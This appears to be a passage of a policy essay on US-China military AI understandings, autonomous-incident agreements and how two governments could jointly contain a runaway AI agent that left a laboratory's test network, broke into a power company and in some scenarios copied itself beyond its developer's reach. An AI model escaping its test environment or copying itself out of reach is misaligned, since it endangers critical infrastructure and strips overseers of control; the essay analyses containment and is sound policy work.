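Washington and Beijing have twice reached an understanding about keeping people in charge of military AI. The first came in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) quotes Sullivan, Biden's adviser, as saying the two countries had never made this statement before. The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

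Neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American advisory body, had nevertheless recommended seeking it from both China and Russia. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that a country has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it is confident that its rivals have not automated theirs. Under the promise, a runaway agent's intrusion into a nuclear network should not set off a launch automatically, though a frightened leader could still order one.

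The second understanding is much vaguer. Bessent described it to CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [AI] makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

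The first of these sentences covers any military decision, but the other two cover only major ones. A Chinese intrusion into an American power company might not count as major, especially since many governments treat hacking as a mild alternative to force. Bessent also did not explain what "involved" means. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds is involved, but has not had time to consider whether the intruder is a runaway agent.

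VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the White House did not answer a request for more detail before publication.

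The United States is also planning more automation. Frudd notes that in September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces have not passed.

The 2024 statement is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding rests on one American official's description, and no Chinese officer could be expected to follow it. To make it useful in a cyber incident, the two governments would have to write it down and say whether it covers retaliatory hacking.

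### Rules of conduct for autonomous systems

Rules about how autonomous systems behave could prevent some incidents from looking like attacks. The best-known proposal is an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ruhl credits the National Security Commission on AI with suggesting it, but Horowitz and Scharre had set it out in detail in January 2021, shortly before the commission published its final report.

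The proposal was meant for military drones, ships and aircraft. States would agree on how these machines should behave when they meet, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult each other about incidents, possibly over a hotline. Other countries can't see a drone's programming from outside, but they could check compliance by watching whether it keeps its distance.

Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old European rules for warships and privateers that spent months at sea without orders. It governed which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how to treat the crews. It failed with submarines in the First World War because a submarine that surfaced to follow the rules became an easy target. An agreement on autonomous systems could also fail if obeying it puts a military at a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre therefore look for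 rules that each side would want to follow anyway, such as a rule that autonomous systems never fire first.

Thomas Shugart developed the idea for the western Pacific in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). He recommends defining possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems, keeping nuclear weapons off those systems, and creating a signal that their operator has lost control. The signal is the closest of the three to an AI incident notice. If a ship broadcast it, everyone nearby would know that the ship's next move might be unintended, though an attacker could send the same signal as cover.

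Players in a war game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought the best way to reduce accidents was for the United States to adopt such rules even if China refuses them or cheats, according to Breaking Defense. This is plausible for rules about keeping a safe distance, which reduce the risk even if only one side follows them. However, scenario exercises described in War on the Rocks indicate that confidence-building measures may not work in a full-blown crisis.

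The evidence behind all this is thin. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the agreement was feasible. After a workshop on such measures, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours thinking about them that day than in all the time before. Ruhl, who supports the idea, manages the fund that made the grant. Support has also come from Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, who recommended the 1972 agreement as a model in February 2020. Horowitz returned to the proposal in *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* (2026) and suggested building on the US-China talks about maritime incidents.

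None of these rules would have restrained the agent at the power company, because it was civilian software and its laboratory never meant it to leave the practice network. But exclusion zones could be useful if governments applied them to computer networks as well as to stretches of sea. Washington and Beijing could agree that none of their autonomous systems, military or civilian, may enter nuclear command networks or hospital networks. Each would then require its laboratories to block access to those networks during tests.

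This would be fairly easy for hospitals, because governments could give the laboratories a list of addresses. It would be harder for nuclear command systems, because neither government would tell its rival where they are. The two governments could instead agree on a list of places agents may go during a test and block everything else, which would also have kept the agent out of the power company.

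If both governments usually obeyed such a ban, an agent found in a hospital would also be more likely to be there by accident. Chinese or American leaders could not rely on that reasoning for an agent found in nuclear command systems, where a single violation could be the start of a war.

### Stopping the agent together

The laboratory can end the incident most directly by stopping the agent. It should also cancel every password, access key and rented machine the agent was using, because these could still work after the agent stops, and another copy or a criminal could use them later.

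Officials first have to find out who is running the agent, which may not be the company that built the model. In October 2026, investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent that were seeking information from a map app. Tencent found no deliberate targeting and traced the activity to its tests of other companies' models, according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). If one of those agents had broken into an American system, Tencent could have stopped it at once, but the model's developer might not have been able to.

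*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require AI companies to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment if necessary. The deadline is slow, but the purpose is right, because a company can stop its own agent but cannot order a cloud provider to keep evidence or ask a foreign ministry for help.

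Engineers on the receiving side should save the logs, disconnect the affected machines and remove the accounts the agent created. They shouldn't rely on blocking addresses, which did not keep the agent out on Saturday. If the two governments are already in contact, the engineers can tell Washington when they are ready, and the laboratory can stop the agent at an agreed minute so that both sides know what to expect in the logs.

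Disconnecting machines can also do harm. In the RAND exercise, players wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but they did not know which systems those were or whether the government could organise the shutdown. They expected to need help from the companies that owned the equipment, some of them abroad, and they worried about the effects on the economy. A power company should therefore know before an incident which connections it can cut without causing a blackout, and have staff who can work the breakers by hand.

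Beijing can do all of this while still suspecting Washington, because its engineers would take the same steps against American spies. To limit what it reveals through joint work, Beijing could first send a few addresses, then share more after seeing Washington act on them.

Other countries may also be involved. Suppose the agent had rented machines in Singapore and used a stolen account in Germany. Washington and Beijing could not lawfully shut down the machines or the account, and Singaporean and German officials might also misread the traffic. Both governments should send those officials the same short message, listing the addresses and times and asking them to stop the machines but preserve their contents. Identical messages from two rivals would be much more convincing than a message from one. The UN's contact directory could help when neither government knows whom to call.

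The agent could also come from a third country. Ruhl imagines a foreign laboratory's AI system building up resources on stock markets while it tries to get into critical infrastructure. In this scenario, China and the United States have only minutes to act together. Cooperation should be easier because neither would have to admit responsibility for the agent. But they could not stop the system directly, so they would have to persuade the government that could.

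Finally, the governments need to agree on when the incident is over. They could both watch the affected networks for three days after the last known activity and then confirm to each other that neither has seen anything new. Beijing could still protest or ask for compensation afterwards.

### When the developer cannot stop it

All of this is much harder if a copy of the model is running somewhere the developer can't reach, because someone stole it or the agent copied itself. The developer can cancel the accounts it knows about and describe how the model behaves, but it can't shut the copy down. A large model needs specialised chips, so cloud companies could search their data centres for machines running it. A smaller model could run in many more places and would be harder to find, and a government that wanted to keep a stolen copy would not help with the search.

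In RAND's exercise, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted to capture copies of the model for study and to keep clean back-ups of critical systems. They also wanted ways to attack the agents, from isolating one infected data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Using such a weapon on another country's territory would be an act of war, whatever the target.

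Retaliating against the developer's government would be pointless here, since that government can't stop the copy either. Beijing might still hold Washington responsible for poor security, but it can raise that after the emergency. Until then, Beijing needs the Americans' help, because they know more about the model than anybody else.

Even a mild attempt to remove an agent can look like an attack. If Chinese engineers grew tired of waiting and broke into the rented American machines to delete it, the cloud provider would see Chinese hackers destroying data on its servers. The agent might also have left a program behind at the power company. If American specialists went in to remove it, Chinese engineers would see a second American intruder in the control network, just after the US government had assured China that the first was a mistake.

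The safest rule is for each government to clean up only the machines on its own territory and give the other whatever information it needs to do the same. If Washington finds the leftover program first, it should send its name and location to the Chinese engineers and let them delete it.

A government might still feel it has to act abroad, for example because a machine in another country is disabling its hospitals and nobody there answers. It should first announce which machine it will enter, what it will do and when it will leave, and do nothing else while inside. The owner could then check the announcement against the machine's logs. Without an announcement, the owner would have to work out from the traces alone whether the intruder came to stop an attack or to start one.
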